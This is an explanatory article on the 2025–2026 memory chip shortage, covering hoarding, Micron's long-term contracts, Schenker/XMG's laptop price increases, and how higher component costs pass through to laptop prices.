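Urbańczyk then interviewed one chip maker and three electronics companies, which he had picked because their stocks had grown. One of the electronics companies had bought enough components for a year of production. Another kept orders it no longer needed because it feared losing its place in the queue. Two of the three admitted to a little panic, and the third denied any. The chip maker said some of the stock had built up because a factory can't finish a product when a single part is missing, so the other parts stay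 on the shelf. Urbańczyk concluded that panic buying was only one of several causes of the increase, though he had expected it to be the cause.

An American survey from the same period seems to contradict him. In January 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce published *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, based on more than 150 responses from chip makers and their customers. Customers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Median demand for the chips buyers highlighted was up to 17% higher than in 2019, factories were running at over 90% of capacity, and respondents named a lack of factory capacity as the main bottleneck. The department also said it found no evidence of hoarding, according to investingLive (2022).

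Both findings can be true, because the Polish figures cover all materials while the American ones cover the scarcest chips. A company can have plenty of the parts it managed to buy and none of the one it needs most. A median also reveals little about the few companies that may hold large stocks, and a company that is hoarding has little reason to tell the government. Even so, the survey is strong evidence that most buyers of the scarcest chips did not have large reserves, and that the shortage would have been serious without any panic.

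Wider measurements of the bullwhip effect don't show how much hoarding contributes to it. *Cash-Flow Bullwhip Effect in the Semiconductor Industry* covers 238 semiconductor companies from 2010 to 2020 and finds an average of 2.77, where anything above 1 means that variation grows on its way up the supply chain. This average combines all the possible causes. Sanabria notes that one well-known study found such amplification to be the exception across whole industries. Chip makers seem to suffer from it more than most manufacturers.

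### How much blame hoarders deserve

Stockpiling mostly moves purchases from one quarter to another. The laptop maker that went from eight weeks of stock to twelve and back again bought 17 weeks' worth in one quarter and nine in another, which together equal what it used in those two quarters. Even if it keeps the extra stock permanently, it makes only a one-time additional purchase of four weeks' worth, or 8% of a year's use and 4% of two years' use.

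The memory shortage has lasted more than a year, and a one-time purchase can't keep prices high for that long. Panic buying could well explain part of why memory prices rose so fast in the autumn of 2025, but much less of why memory was still so expensive in September 2026.

Early purchases also help companies keep production lines running when a delivery fails to arrive, and sell laptops at the old price for a while longer. When the three big memory makers began to restrict stockpiling, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* warned that the restrictions might make consumer prices rise faster, because companies could no longer buy ahead while memory was cheaper.

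AI would have made memory scarce even if every PC maker had ordered only what it needed. In October 2025 OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for a data center project that would need up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) cited the chairman of SK Hynix's parent company as saying that this was about twice the world's monthly production of HBM at the time. A few extra weeks of laptop memory is a small amount in comparison. In an outlook for early 2026, the South Korean technology news site Digital Today put DRAM stocks at only two to three weeks and reported that both suppliers and customers were short of DRAM.

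But the figure of "up to 900,000 wafers" also comes from a buyer that fears a shortage. AI companies have the same reasons as PC makers to ask for more than they will use, and far more money to do it with. If much of the demand for memory turns out to be false, it will probably have come from AI companies.

This uncertainty affects how much limits on purchases can be expected to help. UT News (2020), in a University of Texas article about empty supermarket shelves, argued that rationing works well when hoarding caused the shortage, because fuller shelves calm people down, but only makes the queue longer when production falls short. The 2026 memory shortage comes mostly from limited production. The article goes a little too far in calling limits useless in that case, because they can still stop one buyer from taking another's share.

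### Contracts that buyers can't cancel

The simplest way for a supplier to end the rationing game is to ignore order sizes and divide scarce goods according to what each customer bought in the past. Lee and colleagues report that General Motors did this with its dealers and Hewlett-Packard with its fast-selling products. In the example, each of the five makers would get 80 units whether it ordered 100 or 1,000, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating. However, a new or growing company gets too little under this method, because its past purchases were small.

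In January 2026, the memory makers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were asking buyers to name their end customers and the volumes those customers had ordered, to make sure that the demand was genuine. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) reports this, citing an account based on unnamed sources in Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication. The check makes sense for a company that builds servers for a particular cloud provider, but it is harder to apply to a laptop brand, which sells to the public and can only offer a forecast.

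A contract that makes it expensive for buyers to exaggerate their needs works better. In one described by Lee and colleagues, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. It may change the forecast by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and must then take what it has ordered. Han (2026) reported in *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* that by July 2026 the shortage was pushing electronics manufacturers into much longer commitments.

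Micron has published the most detail about these commitments. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had signed 16 "strategic customer agreements", which Rißka described in *Versorgungssicherheit bis 2030* for ComputerBase. They typically run for five years, or three for the car industry, and cover a fifth of Micron's DRAM and a third of the NAND flash it will make in that time. A buyer can usually get out of an ordinary long-term agreement by paying a penalty of perhaps 30%, but Micron's new agreements are "take-or-pay", which means the customer commits to specific volumes and must pay for them even if it no longer wants them. Most set a minimum and a maximum price.

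At the minimum prices, 14 of the 16 agreements are worth about $100 billion. Customers have backed them with $22 billion in financial commitments, including about $18 billion in cash deposits with Micron, according to S&P Global (2026). A purchasing manager who orders 125 units to get 100 would reconsider if the company had to pay for all 125 and make a large deposit first. The contracts do not prevent hoarding, however, because a company that expects prices to keep rising can still reserve more than it needs if it is willing to pay. Such an order would be genuine, as were the Chinese stores' rushed orders for detergent.

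Few, if any, of the customers can be PC makers. Four are very large, three are medium-sized, and the rest are smaller companies from the car industry, according to Platform Aeronaut's transcript of Micron's June earnings call. Fortune (2026) identifies the four largest as cloud companies and describes the medium-sized ones only as technology companies.

Every such contract leaves less for the other buyers. In the example of the five PC makers, each still needs 100 units, and the supplier can still make 400. Suppose some of them sign binding contracts for their full 100, and the supplier divides the rest equally among the others.

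| Makers with a contract | Units left for the others | What each of the others receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 80 |
| 1 | 300 | 75 |
| 2 | 200 | about 67 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The total shortfall is 100 units in every row, and no one has lied. The first contract takes only five units from each of the other makers, but once four makers have signed, the fifth gets nothing. Micron expects these agreements to provide at least half of its revenue once it has completed them.

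Large buyers accept hard terms to avoid being supplied last. Tom's Hardware, citing DigiTimes, reports that all three memory makers have signed contracts, mainly with big North American technology companies, that leave the final price open until the end of the term. If the market price has risen by then, the customer pays the difference. A cloud company can absorb that bill, but a small PC builder can't easily agree to such terms because it will have sold the computers long before it learns what their memory cost.

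Small PC builders may eventually benefit from other companies' contracts, because Micron plans to spend the guaranteed income on research and new capacity, including factories in Idaho and Taiwan. With $100 billion in enforceable orders, Micron also runs less risk of adding capacity for demand that isn't real.

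## Schenker's price rises of September and October 2026

Schenker Technologies is almost certainly too small for contracts like Micron's. The Leipzig company traces its history to 2002. It sells mostly gaming laptops under the XMG brand, and business laptops and workstations under the Schenker brand. Private customers buy them mainly from bestware, an online shop where they can configure a laptop or desktop PC. The company then assembles each machine in-house.

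Brands that stock shops with finished laptops pay for the memory months before the laptops sell. Schenker buys many of its parts closer to the sale, so its customers pay close to the current price of memory. In a roadmap from spring 2026, XMG (2026) told customers that its "just-in-time production" makes it react faster to costs than brands with large stocks bought at earlier prices. Those brands' laptops might stay affordable for longer. Asus's stocks gave it this kind of delay in late 2025.

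Schenker does keep some stock, which can temporarily distort its prices. In the roadmap, it announced laptops with a new version of Nvidia's RTX 5070 graphics chip that has 12 GB of graphics memory. This chip would normally cost clearly less than the faster RTX 5070 Ti. But Schenker had bought its 5070 Ti chips at older prices, so it expected laptops with either chip to cost about the same until that stock ran out, when the 5070 Ti would become more expensive too. Schenker's prices can therefore jump months after the underlying costs rise.

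Schenker had already raised prices in February, when the XMG Apex 17, a large gaming laptop, went from €1,899 to €2,049 within days of a review, according to Notebookcheck's *XMG Apex 17 gets significantly more expensive*. Schenker attributed the increase to higher component costs and said more changes might follow.

### Two increases in two weeks

Schenker announced the September increase on Reddit, according to TechRadar's *'This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs'*, and published the full list in a ComputerBase forum thread that it uses for price changes. Most increases were €100 to €150. The largest was €300, for the Key 18 Pro, an 18-inch workstation.

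The XMG Neo 16, a gaming laptop introduced at the end of August, kept its starting price, but its most expensive graphics option, the RTX 5090, went up by €120. Bestware's undated product list, *SCHENKER KEY*, has the Key 18 Pro at €3,329, probably its price before the increase. XMG gave the Neo 16's launch prices in its announcement of the laptop.

| Item | Price before | Change on 18 September | Increase |
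|---|---|---|---|
| Schenker Key 18 Pro, starting price | €3,329 (probable) | +€300 | 9% |
| XMG Neo 16, starting price | €3,199 | none | 0% |
| XMG Neo 16, RTX 5090 option | €1,295 | +€120 | 9% |

A starting price is the price of the cheapest configuration, so it can give a misleading idea of what buyers pay. The price of a Neo 16 with an RTX 5090 rose from €4,494 to €4,614, although the model's starting price did not change. On two other models, Schenker raised the starting price but slightly reduced the surcharge for an RTX 5070. Ernicke notes that the reduction did not fully offset the increase, but the price with that chip rose by less than the starting price did.

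The XMG Evo and Schenker Connect, Element and Work series kept their old prices in September. More expensive memory can't by itself explain which models' prices changed, because the Schenker Connect 15 also uses replaceable DDR5 memory. Schenker may still have had cheaper parts for these laptops. Graphics costs are another possible reason, since they mainly affect gaming laptops and workstations.

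On 2 October, two weeks after the first increase, Schenker announced another. Starting prices were now €70 to €350 higher than at the beginning of September, before the first increase. The XMG Apex 16 had gone up by €300, and the Apex 16 Max and Apex 17 by €350 each. All three come with 32 GB of memory at the starting price. On the Apex 16 and Apex 16 Max, the option of a Ryzen 9 9955HX processor also cost €40 more.

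Only some Schenker-brand models still sold at their old prices, according to Ernicke. The prices of the XMG Evo series and the starting price of the Neo 16, which did not rise in September, must therefore have risen since. If the Apex 17 still cost €2,049 at the beginning of September, it now cost €2,399, about a quarter more than in early February. Its actual price may have been higher, since Schenker had warned in the spring that further increases seemed unavoidable.

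Schenker said it raised prices in October because the memory market had tightened considerably again within a few weeks and because of the euro's movement against the dollar. Memory makers price their chips in dollars, so a weaker euro makes a module more expensive in Germany even if its dollar price stays the same.

This second reason is easy to check because the exchange rate is public, and its effect is probably fairly small. If a laptop contained €1,500 of parts priced in dollars, a 2% fall in the euro would add about €31 to their cost. The euro would have to lose about a tenth of its value to explain a €200 increase in the shop price, which includes 19% value added tax (VAT). Major currencies hardly ever fall that far in a month, so most of the larger increases must have had other causes.

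### How Schenker measured the sixfold rise

Schenker supported its case with an index of laptop memory prices. It chose three DDR5 SO-DIMMs that were still widely available and took their lowest price each month on Geizhals, a price comparison site popular in Germany and Austria. It set July 2025 as 1. By September 2026 the index was close to 6, a rise of almost 500%.

This is a reasonable way to show customers how the market has moved. Geizhals lists prices from many shops, so Schenker can't make them up, and an outsider who knows which modules Schenker chose can repeat the calculation. Shop prices include VAT and the shop's margin, but if these are constant percentages, they don't change the ratio between prices on two dates. A module that rises from €50 to €300 with VAT has become six times as expensive with or without the tax.

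Using the lowest price is more of a problem. One shop with five modules left can set it, while a company that needs several hundred has to pay more. A special offer in July 2025 would also make the later increase look larger. If most shops charged €44 for a module that month and one charged €40, a lowest price of €240 now would be a sixfold rise in the index, but about a 5.5-fold rise from the usual July price.

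Three modules are also a small sample. Schenker chose modules that shops still had in September 2026, which excluded any that had sold out. The prices of those may have risen more before they sold out, so the index could be too low. It could also be too high if prices were unusually low in the starting month. The index is therefore good evidence of a roughly five- or sixfold rise, but not of the exact number.

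Other measurements support that range. The desktop memory series from ComputerBase, Gamers Nexus and Hardwareluxx had reached 4.6 to 4.9 times their old levels, and TechRadar's *The RAM crisis is getting worse* put DDR5 at 5.5 times its price before the crisis. Schenker's figure is a little higher, which could be because prices rose more for laptop modules than for desktop ones, or because Schenker used the lowest prices.

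The headline of Morales's article gives the period as twelve months, but July 2025 to September 2026 is about fourteen. "Almost six times since July 2025" is the safer description, because prices may already have begun to rise in the summer of 2025. If laptop memory became 10% more expensive between July and September of that year, for example, a sixfold rise since July would be about 5.5-fold over the twelve months to September 2026.

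Schenker also said that its own purchase prices had risen by a similar proportion. Those prices matter more to the price of its laptops than the Geizhals index does, but only Schenker and its suppliers can check the claim. It is plausible because a small company that buys memory shortly before using it has little protection from changes in market prices, though Schenker's suppliers may have charged it more or less than the cheapest shop in any given month.

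### How much of the increase memory explains

Most of the sixfold rise happened well before the price increases of September. XMG's spring roadmap already showed laptop memory at almost five times its lowest price since August 2025. By September 2026 it had reached almost six times that price, a further rise of roughly 20%. The sixfold rise helps explain why a laptop costs more than in the summer of 2025, but a price increase in September should reflect only the costs that Schenker had not yet passed on.

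The industry executive quoted by TrendForce put the price of a 16 GB DDR5 module at $40 in July 2025. The two modules needed for a 32 GB laptop would have cost about €70 before tax at the exchange rate then. Each one-point rise in the index, whether from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 6, therefore adds roughly another €70, or a little over €80 with VAT.

The rise in the XMG indexes from almost 5 to almost 6 would therefore account for about €80 of a €100–150 increase on a 32 GB laptop. More expensive SSDs and graphics memory could easily account for the rest. This estimate relies on a price given by one anonymous executive, and the two indexes have slightly different starting points, but the result is compatible with Schenker's explanation.

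The October increase is harder to explain by the price of memory modules alone. If the Apex 16 Max went up by the usual €100 to €150 in September, its second increase was €200 to €250. To account for all of that, memory prices would have had to rise by 40–50%, from six times their old level to between eight and nine times.

Schenker might have received much worse offers from its suppliers that month. It might also have used up a batch of cheaper memory or graphics chips and had to reorder at current prices, so that customers paid for several months of cost increases at once. The prices of other parts and the euro's exchange rate would have added something to the increase. The public figures fit all of these explanations, and also a somewhat higher profit on each laptop.

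### Costs that outsiders cannot see

Schenker said that, besides memory, it was paying more in September for circuit boards, electronic components, processors, graphics chips and graphics memory. Ernicke also cites a TrendForce estimate that the processor, DRAM and SSD now make up 68% of the cost of the parts in a typical mainstream laptop.

Graphics memory is a special kind of DRAM that sits next to the graphics chip, so a DRAM shortage can raise the cost of both a gaming laptop's main memory and its graphics memory. The laptop version of the RTX 5090 has 24 GB of graphics memory, compared with 12 GB for the RTX 5070 Ti in the basic Neo 16. The €120 increase for the RTX 5090 fits a rise in the price of graphics memory, though a shortage of graphics chips would have the same effect.

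XMG admitted in the spring that customers can't easily follow this part of its costs. Shops sell SO-DIMMs and SSDs separately, so anyone can look up their prices, but nobody sells graphics memory to people who build their own PCs. Manufacturers normally solder a gaming laptop's processor and graphics chip to its main board. Customers can't look up what Schenker pays for the graphics memory, processors and graphics chips in its laptops.

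There is some indirect evidence that graphics memory was scarce. In its spring roadmap, XMG limited the 12 GB version of the RTX 5070 to two models because the denser memory chips it needs were hard to get, and XMG did not want to spread a small supply over too many laptops. In September, TechRadar also relayed a report that Micron had stopped making one type of graphics memory, which could reduce Nvidia's supply.

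In the spring, XMG said that prices for circuit board materials and power management chips were rising, but less severely than those of memory and storage. By September, Schenker gave these costs more weight in explaining its price rises. They may well have become a larger factor, but without amounts in euros an outsider can't tell whether circuit boards added €5 or €50 to the cost of a laptop.

High memory prices also affected which laptops Schenker offered. It expected to phase out the cheaper "Value Editions" of two XMG models because it could no longer maintain their discounts. XMG had also stopped developing a laptop with AMD's Strix Halo, a processor that makes most sense with 128 GB of memory, partly because memory was expensive and hard to plan for. A comparison of starting prices does not capture these changes.

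### Margins and the promise of lower prices

In September Schenker said it was not applying a general margin increase and wanted to pass on its actual purchase prices as directly as possible. In October it said again that the new prices reflected higher purchasing costs and were not meant to widen its margins.

"Margin" here could mean an amount in euros or a percentage of the price. Suppose a laptop costs Schenker €1,600 and sells for €2,000 before tax, a margin of €400 or 20%. If the parts become €200 more expensive, Schenker can charge €2,200 and still earn €400, but its percentage margin falls to about 18%. It can also keep the margin at 20% by charging €2,250 and earning €450. In both cases it could truthfully say that it had not widened its margin, although customers pay €50 more in the second.

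It is unclear from Schenker's statements which of these it does. "As directly as possible" sounds more like the first, but a company that sells fewer laptops at higher prices may need to earn more on each one to cover its rent and wages. Published accounts might eventually help, but German limited companies have up to a year after their financial year ends to publish them, and smaller ones can leave out the profit and loss statement.

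The September changes were uneven, which gives some support to Schenker's account. Schenker left the prices of several series unchanged and reduced the surcharge for one graphics chip on two models, as one would expect if costs differ from part to part. A company using the news about memory as an excuse could have raised every price by the same percentage. This is weak evidence, though, because a company can also raise prices most where its customers are least likely to object.

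Competition also limits what Schenker can charge. When the price of the Apex 17 rose to €2,049 in February, Notebookcheck found laptops with the same RTX 5060 graphics chip from about €1,000. One of them, a Lenovo Legion at €1,519, had scored higher than the Apex 17 in Notebookcheck's tests. The Apex 17 has a much faster processor than most of these rivals, and some buyers value being able to choose the parts, but others would buy elsewhere if Schenker raised prices by much more than it needed to cover its costs.

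The limit is tighter for memory upgrades because many of Schenker's laptops have replaceable modules. A customer who finds the surcharge for extra memory too high can order less and buy another module elsewhere. Customers can't do this with graphics memory, so if Schenker did want to earn more from the shortage, graphics options would be safer for this than memory upgrades.

Schenker also promised to lower its prices if its purchase costs fell. XMG said in the spring that it had been able to reduce upgrade prices relatively quickly in the past. Upgrade prices cover options such as extra memory, whereas a starting price also includes circuit boards, processors and other parts that may stay expensive. Another laptop maker, Framework, had already refunded earlier customers after it bought some memory more cheaply, but Schenker did not promise refunds.

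This promise will be easier to test than anything else Schenker said about its pricing. Bestware shows the current surcharge for memory, and Geizhals shows what similar modules cost in shops. If SO-DIMM prices fall for several months and Schenker's surcharges don't, customers will have good reason to doubt the earlier claims about margins. A delay of a few weeks would prove little, because Schenker first has to sell laptops with the memory it bought at the higher price.

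### Schenker's warning about 2027

Schenker's warning about memory supply, as Morales reports it, gives no end date. He paraphrases XMG as expecting DRAM and NAND flash to remain tight "through next year and beyond", although his headline says that the shortage will last through 2027. The warning also concerns supply rather than prices, and memory can remain scarce without becoming more expensive every month.

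The company had been moving toward this view for almost a year. In its roadmap for the end of 2025, XMG (2025) said that demand from AI could keep pushing up memory costs and that a rapid improvement was unlikely. In the spring of 2026, it more cautiously told customers that a reliable long-term price forecast was not possible.

XMG openly based much of its 2025 outlook on media reports. A small laptop maker knows what its suppliers charge and how long they take to deliver, but it has no special knowledge of how many wafers Samsung will start in 2027. XMG's warning agrees with those of IDC, TrendForce and the memory makers, but it probably relies partly on them, so it should not count as separate confirmation of their forecasts.

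A warning of higher prices can also help a company sell laptops now. The 2025 roadmap appeared during XMG's Black Friday sale and told readers that a laptop bought in the sale would not become drastically cheaper within weeks. This was still good advice, because someone who waited until the following autumn would have paid several hundred euros more for some of the same models.

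## How dearer memory raises the price of a laptop

Laptop memory cost almost six times as much in September 2026 as in July 2025, but most of Schenker's laptops went up by a few hundred euros at most that autumn, partly because Schenker had already raised some prices. Even over the whole period, no laptop became six times as expensive, because memory was a small part of the total price when the rise began. Buyers also pay for the processor, screen, battery, assembly, shipping and the shop's costs.

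### The bill of materials

The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one product. To work out how much it rises, multiply each part's original share of the bill by the percentage rise in that part's price, then add up the results:

rise in the bill = (share of part 1 × its price rise) + (share of part 2 × its price rise) + …

A sixfold price is a rise of 500%, so if memory was 10% of the bill, the increase adds 10% × 500% = 50% to the total. The table applies this calculation to a whole laptop. TrendForce puts the normal share of the bill at about 15% for DRAM and the SSD together, and about 45% with the processor included. Acer's estimate of 8–10% for memory suggests splitting the 15% into 10% for DRAM and 5% for the SSD. The SSD's price rise is the one-year average from ComputerBase that Ernicke cites. The processor's 15% rise is close to what Intel had added to the price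 of some cheaper models by March 2026.

| Part | Original share of the bill | Price rise | Adds to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 10% | 500% | 50% |
| SSD | 5% | 129% | 6.5% |
| Processor | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Everything else | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole laptop | 100% | | 61% |

The parts of this laptop cost 61% more, and memory accounts for most of that. The increase depends heavily on memory's original share of the bill, which varies a lot between models. Club386's *Rising CPU and memory prices likely to push global notebook shipments down* reports TrendForce's ranges as 10–25% of the bill for memory and SSD together, 15–30% for the processor and around 25% for a graphics chip. Multiplying the price of DRAM by six adds 25% to the cost of the parts in a gaming laptop where DRAM was only 5% of the bill, and doubles it in a cheap laptop where DRAM was 20%.

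The calculation has to use the shares from before memory prices rose. By the autumn of 2026 memory was a much larger part of the bill of materials because of the price increase, so multiplying that later share by the 500% counts most of the increase twice.

### TrendForce's $900 notebook

TrendForce has applied this reasoning twice to the same machine, a mainstream notebook with a list price of $900 in the first quarter of 2025, before memory became scarce. *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (March 2026) put DRAM and the SSD at more than 30% of the bill of materials, up from about 15%. With processors also more expensive, the combined share of DRAM, SSD and processor could rise from about 45% to around 58%. If the brand and retailers kept their usual margins, the price would have to rise by nearly 40%, to about $1,250.

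Six months later the figures were much worse. On 4 September, TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026) put the processor, DRAM and SSD at 68% of a notebook's bill of materials in the third quarter. To earn the same gross margin (the share of the price left after the cost of making the product) as in early 2025, a brand would have to charge about 80% more, or roughly $1,620 for a $900 notebook. TrendForce was estimating the price needed to protect margins, and did not predict that shops would charge this much.

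The two shares are enough to estimate how much the parts bill rose. For every $100 of the original bill, the processor, DRAM and SSD cost $45 and all the other parts cost $55. If the other parts still cost $55 but now make up only 32% of the bill, the new bill is $55 ÷ 0.32, or about $172, a rise of about 72%. The processor, DRAM and SSD now cost $117 instead of $45, about 2.6 times as much.

Processors rose far less than that, so memory and storage must have risen far more. If the processor's cost rose by 20%, from 30 to 36, the combined cost of DRAM and the SSD rose from 15 to 81, or 5.4 times the old figure. SSD prices in German shops had only slightly more than doubled, but TrendForce models what notebook brands pay, and it starts several months earlier.

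The 72% from this calculation is also lower than TrendForce's 80%. The two should match, because a brand that keeps its percentage margin raises its price in proportion to its costs. The most likely reason for the gap is that the other parts also became more expensive. In January, TrendForce's *Dual Pressure from Rising CPU and Memory Prices* (2026) already listed circuit boards, batteries and power-management chips among the parts with rising prices. If the whole bill rose by 80%, to 180, the other parts would cost 32% of that, about 58, only 5% more than before. The March figures have a similar gap, which a rise of about 6% in the other parts would close. Rounding may also account for some of the difference.

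HP's costs provide a rough check on TrendForce's figures. Ehsan (2026) reported in *HP Earnings* in November that memory went from 15% to 40% of the cost of a PC's parts in a year. If its other parts cost the same as before, HP's parts bill rose by about 42% (85 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 142) and its memory cost almost quadrupled. The increase is roughly in line with TrendForce's, though well below it. The calculation leaves out dearer processors, and one of the world's largest PC makers should get better memory prices than most. HP also sells many business PCs, whose parts may differ from those of a $900 notebook.

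### Two ways to pass on the same cost

Pass-through is a seller's price increase as a percentage of its cost increase. If a laptop costs €100 more to make and its price goes up by €70, the pass-through is 70%. It can exceed 100% under a common pricing rule, so a figure that high isn't necessarily a sign of profiteering.

If a laptop sells for €900 before tax and contains €600 of parts, the remaining €300 pays for assembly, shipping, wages, the shop and everyone's profit. A 72% rise in the price of the parts adds €432. As in the Schenker example, the seller can raise the price by only that €432 and keep its €300, or raise it further to keep its percentage margin, here a third of the price.

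| | Before | Adds the cost in euros | Keeps the percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | €600 | €1,032 | €1,032 |
| Left after parts | €300 | €300 | €516 |
| Price before tax | €900 | €1,332 | €1,548 |
| Price with 19% VAT | €1,071 | €1,585 | €1,842 |
| Rise in price | | 48% | 72% |
| Pass-through before tax | | 100% | 150% |

The same memory cost therefore leads to two shop prices €257 apart. TrendForce's estimates of nearly 40% and 80% use the second rule, so they are high estimates of what buyers would pay. A brand that only wanted to recover its extra costs could charge much less.

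A seller may have reasons other than greed for keeping its percentage margin, because some of its other costs rise with the price of parts. It needs more cash to hold the same number of modules in stock, warranty repairs cost more, and card companies charge a percentage of the sale. But these costs seem unlikely to add up to €216 on this laptop, so a seller that followed the second rule exactly would probably make more profit on each one.

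Several companies usually handle a memory chip before it reaches the buyer, and each may pass on a different percentage of a cost increase. Williams, Durand and colleagues explain in *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the Office of Fair Trading, then a British competition authority, that these percentages multiply. If a laptop brand passes on 80% of its extra cost and the shop passes on 125% of the brand's increase, the buyer pays 100% of the original increase. If both pass on 125%, the buyer pays about 156%.

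### When sellers pass on all of a cost increase

Sellers of petrol and basic groceries come close to following the first rule. In *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks* (2023), Sangani compared wholesale and retail petrol prices at stations in Perth, Australia, over two decades. When the wholesale price rose by one cent per litre, stations raised their own prices by 0.99 cents within eight weeks. If stations had kept a fixed percentage markup, those with larger markups would have passed on more than the others, but they did not.

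He then tracked the prices of six groceries in the United States, including coffee, rice and minced beef. Within a year, shops passed on close to the full increase in raw material costs for five of them, and about 69% for sugar. Many earlier studies compared percentage changes and concluded that sellers absorb part of such increases. When coffee beans become 10% more expensive, the shop price of coffee rises by less than 5%, but that can still be the full increase in cents, because the beans are only part of the price.

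Sangani's data are good, but the products they cover are a poor guide to laptops. He chose goods for which he could work out exactly how much raw material each unit needs, such as petrol. Many people can put off buying a laptop for a year when the price goes up, but nobody does that with petrol. The increase in memory prices is also unusually large, and few petrol stations have had to deal with a sixfold rise in a key cost.

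Theory helps explain why a seller might absorb some of the cost. Suppose a company is the only seller of a laptop, and the number it sells is 2,000 minus the price in euros. If each laptop costs €800 to make, the most profitable price is €1,400, at which the company sells 600 and makes a profit of €360,000. If the cost rises to €900 and the company passes on the full €100, it sells 500 and earns €300,000. If it passes on nothing, it sells 600 and also earns €300,000. If it raises the price to €1,450, it sells 550 and earns €302,500, the most it can. With linear demand like this, the company passes on exactly half of the increase.

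The result changes if the customers who remain at higher prices are those who care least about price. If a 1% price rise cuts the company's sales by 3% at any price, its most profitable price is always one and a half times its cost. It then adds €150 for every €100 of extra cost, as in the percentage rule above. Williams and colleagues explain in their review that pass-through depends on the curvature of demand, meaning how buyers' sensitivity changes as the price rises, and that it can exceed 100%. They found little research that had measured this curvature for real products.

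Competition usually pushes pass-through of a shared cost toward 100%. Companies that compete hard have little profit with which to absorb a large increase, and they lose few customers to each other if they all raise prices together. But in the textbook case of perfect competition, where every seller offers the same product at the market price, a company can't pass on a cost that its competitors don't have.

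The memory shortage is somewhere between these cases, because every PC maker's costs rise, but by different amounts. If large brands pay €200 extra per laptop and a small builder without a contract pays €260, the builder can probably pass on the first €200, since its competitors' prices are rising too. It has to absorb the other €60 or persuade customers that its laptops are worth the higher price. So small builders may pass on a smaller share of their added costs than large brands do, even while raising their prices by more euros.

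Pass-through rates measured in other industries vary widely. In several American manufacturing industries, companies passed on about 70% of cost changes caused by energy prices in the short to medium term, according to Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker's *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*. *The Pass-through of Retail Crime* (2024), a study of cannabis shops, notes that a number of studies have found rates above 100%. This research doesn't give a reliable rate for laptops, but it suggests that a rate around 100% is more likely than a very low or very high one.

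HP's accounts suggest that it fell short of both rules in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its PC revenue rose by 14% although it shipped 29% fewer machines, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026), so revenue per PC rose by about 61%. Its operating margin on PCs fell from 5.8% to 3.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). Together, these figures imply that operating profit per machine fell by about 17%. HP also sold more to businesses and less to consumers, so the mix of PCs changed as well as their prices.

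TrendForce doesn't seem to expect brands to pass on the whole cost increase either. In October, TrendForce's *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026) forecast that notebook shipments would fall by only a few percent in 2027. According to Evertiq's account of the same research, *Rising component costs could push notebook shipments lower in 2027* (2026), the fall could be considerably steeper if brands passed on the full increase.

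### Cheap laptops and round prices

If sellers raise the prices of cheap and expensive products by the same number of euros, the cheap ones rise more in percentage terms. NBER's *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* (2026) summarizes Sangani's work showing this for American groceries. When coffee bean prices rose 10%, the price of the cheapest fifth of coffees rose about 5.7% and that of the most expensive fifth about 1.8%. Sangani's *Cheapflation Cycles* (2026) presents evidence of the same pattern outside food.

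Dearer memory should raise the price of cheap laptops by a larger percentage than that of expensive ones, though expensive laptops often have more memory, which narrows the gap. Suppose a 16 GB module goes from €40 to €240 and the laptop maker passes on the full increase. A €500 laptop with one module goes up by €200, or 40%, and a €2,000 laptop with two modules goes up by €400, or 20%.

A 40% increase is hard to sell to someone with €500 to spend, so makers of cheap laptops have a strong reason to reduce the memory instead. A TrendForce analyst interviewed by Kao (2026) for *Notebook shipments expected to decline 13%* said that brands were lowering the specifications of their entry-level models by June 2026. In the same month, Notebookcheck's *Laptop prices climb as RAM becomes a major cost driver* reported that notebooks with 8 GB were coming back. Comparing price tags misses this kind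 of price rise, in which a laptop still costs €500 but has 8 GB of memory instead of 16 GB.

Smaller cost increases can also take a while to show up in laptop prices, because shops like prices such as €899 and €999. In an American court case about laptop batteries, battery makers argued that an alleged overcharge of $2.16 per laptop could not have reached consumers, because laptop prices move in much bigger steps. Arduini (2026), in *Focal Pricing Constraints and Pass-Through of Input Cost Changes*, shows that it could have. Most laptops would keep their old price, but the extra $2.16 would push a few that were already close to the next step up to it, raising their price by $10 or more.

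Suppose all laptop prices end in 99 and the parts become €20 more expensive. If the prices that sellers would ideally charge are spread evenly between these price points, about one laptop in five goes up by €100 and the other four don't change. The average increase is still €20. Arduini proves that the average increase stays the same under several standard models of competition, and approximately the same in others. An unchanged price on a single laptop is therefore weak evidence that the maker absorbed the cost, and a €100 jump is weak evidence that it charged too much.

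### How old stock delays the increase

A company that intends to pass on the full increase in memory prices may still delay doing so while it uses memory it bought at the old price. The length of the delay depends partly on how the company calculates the cost of its inventory.

Suppose a laptop maker holds eight weeks' supply of modules that cost €100 each. The price then doubles, and each week the company replaces the modules it uses at €200 each. If it assumes the oldest modules are used first, its cost per module stays at €100 for eight weeks and then jumps to €200. If it uses a weighted average of everything in the warehouse, the cost rises from the first delivery. After one week, an eighth of the stock is new, so the average is €112.50. Each later delivery closes an eighth of the remaining gap to €200.

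| Weeks since the price doubled | Price of a new module | Cost if oldest stock goes first | Cost by weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €200 | €100 | €100 |
| 4 | €200 | €100 | €141 |
| 8 | €200 | €100, then €200 | €166 |
| 12 | €200 | €200 | €180 |
| 16 | €200 | €200 | €188 |

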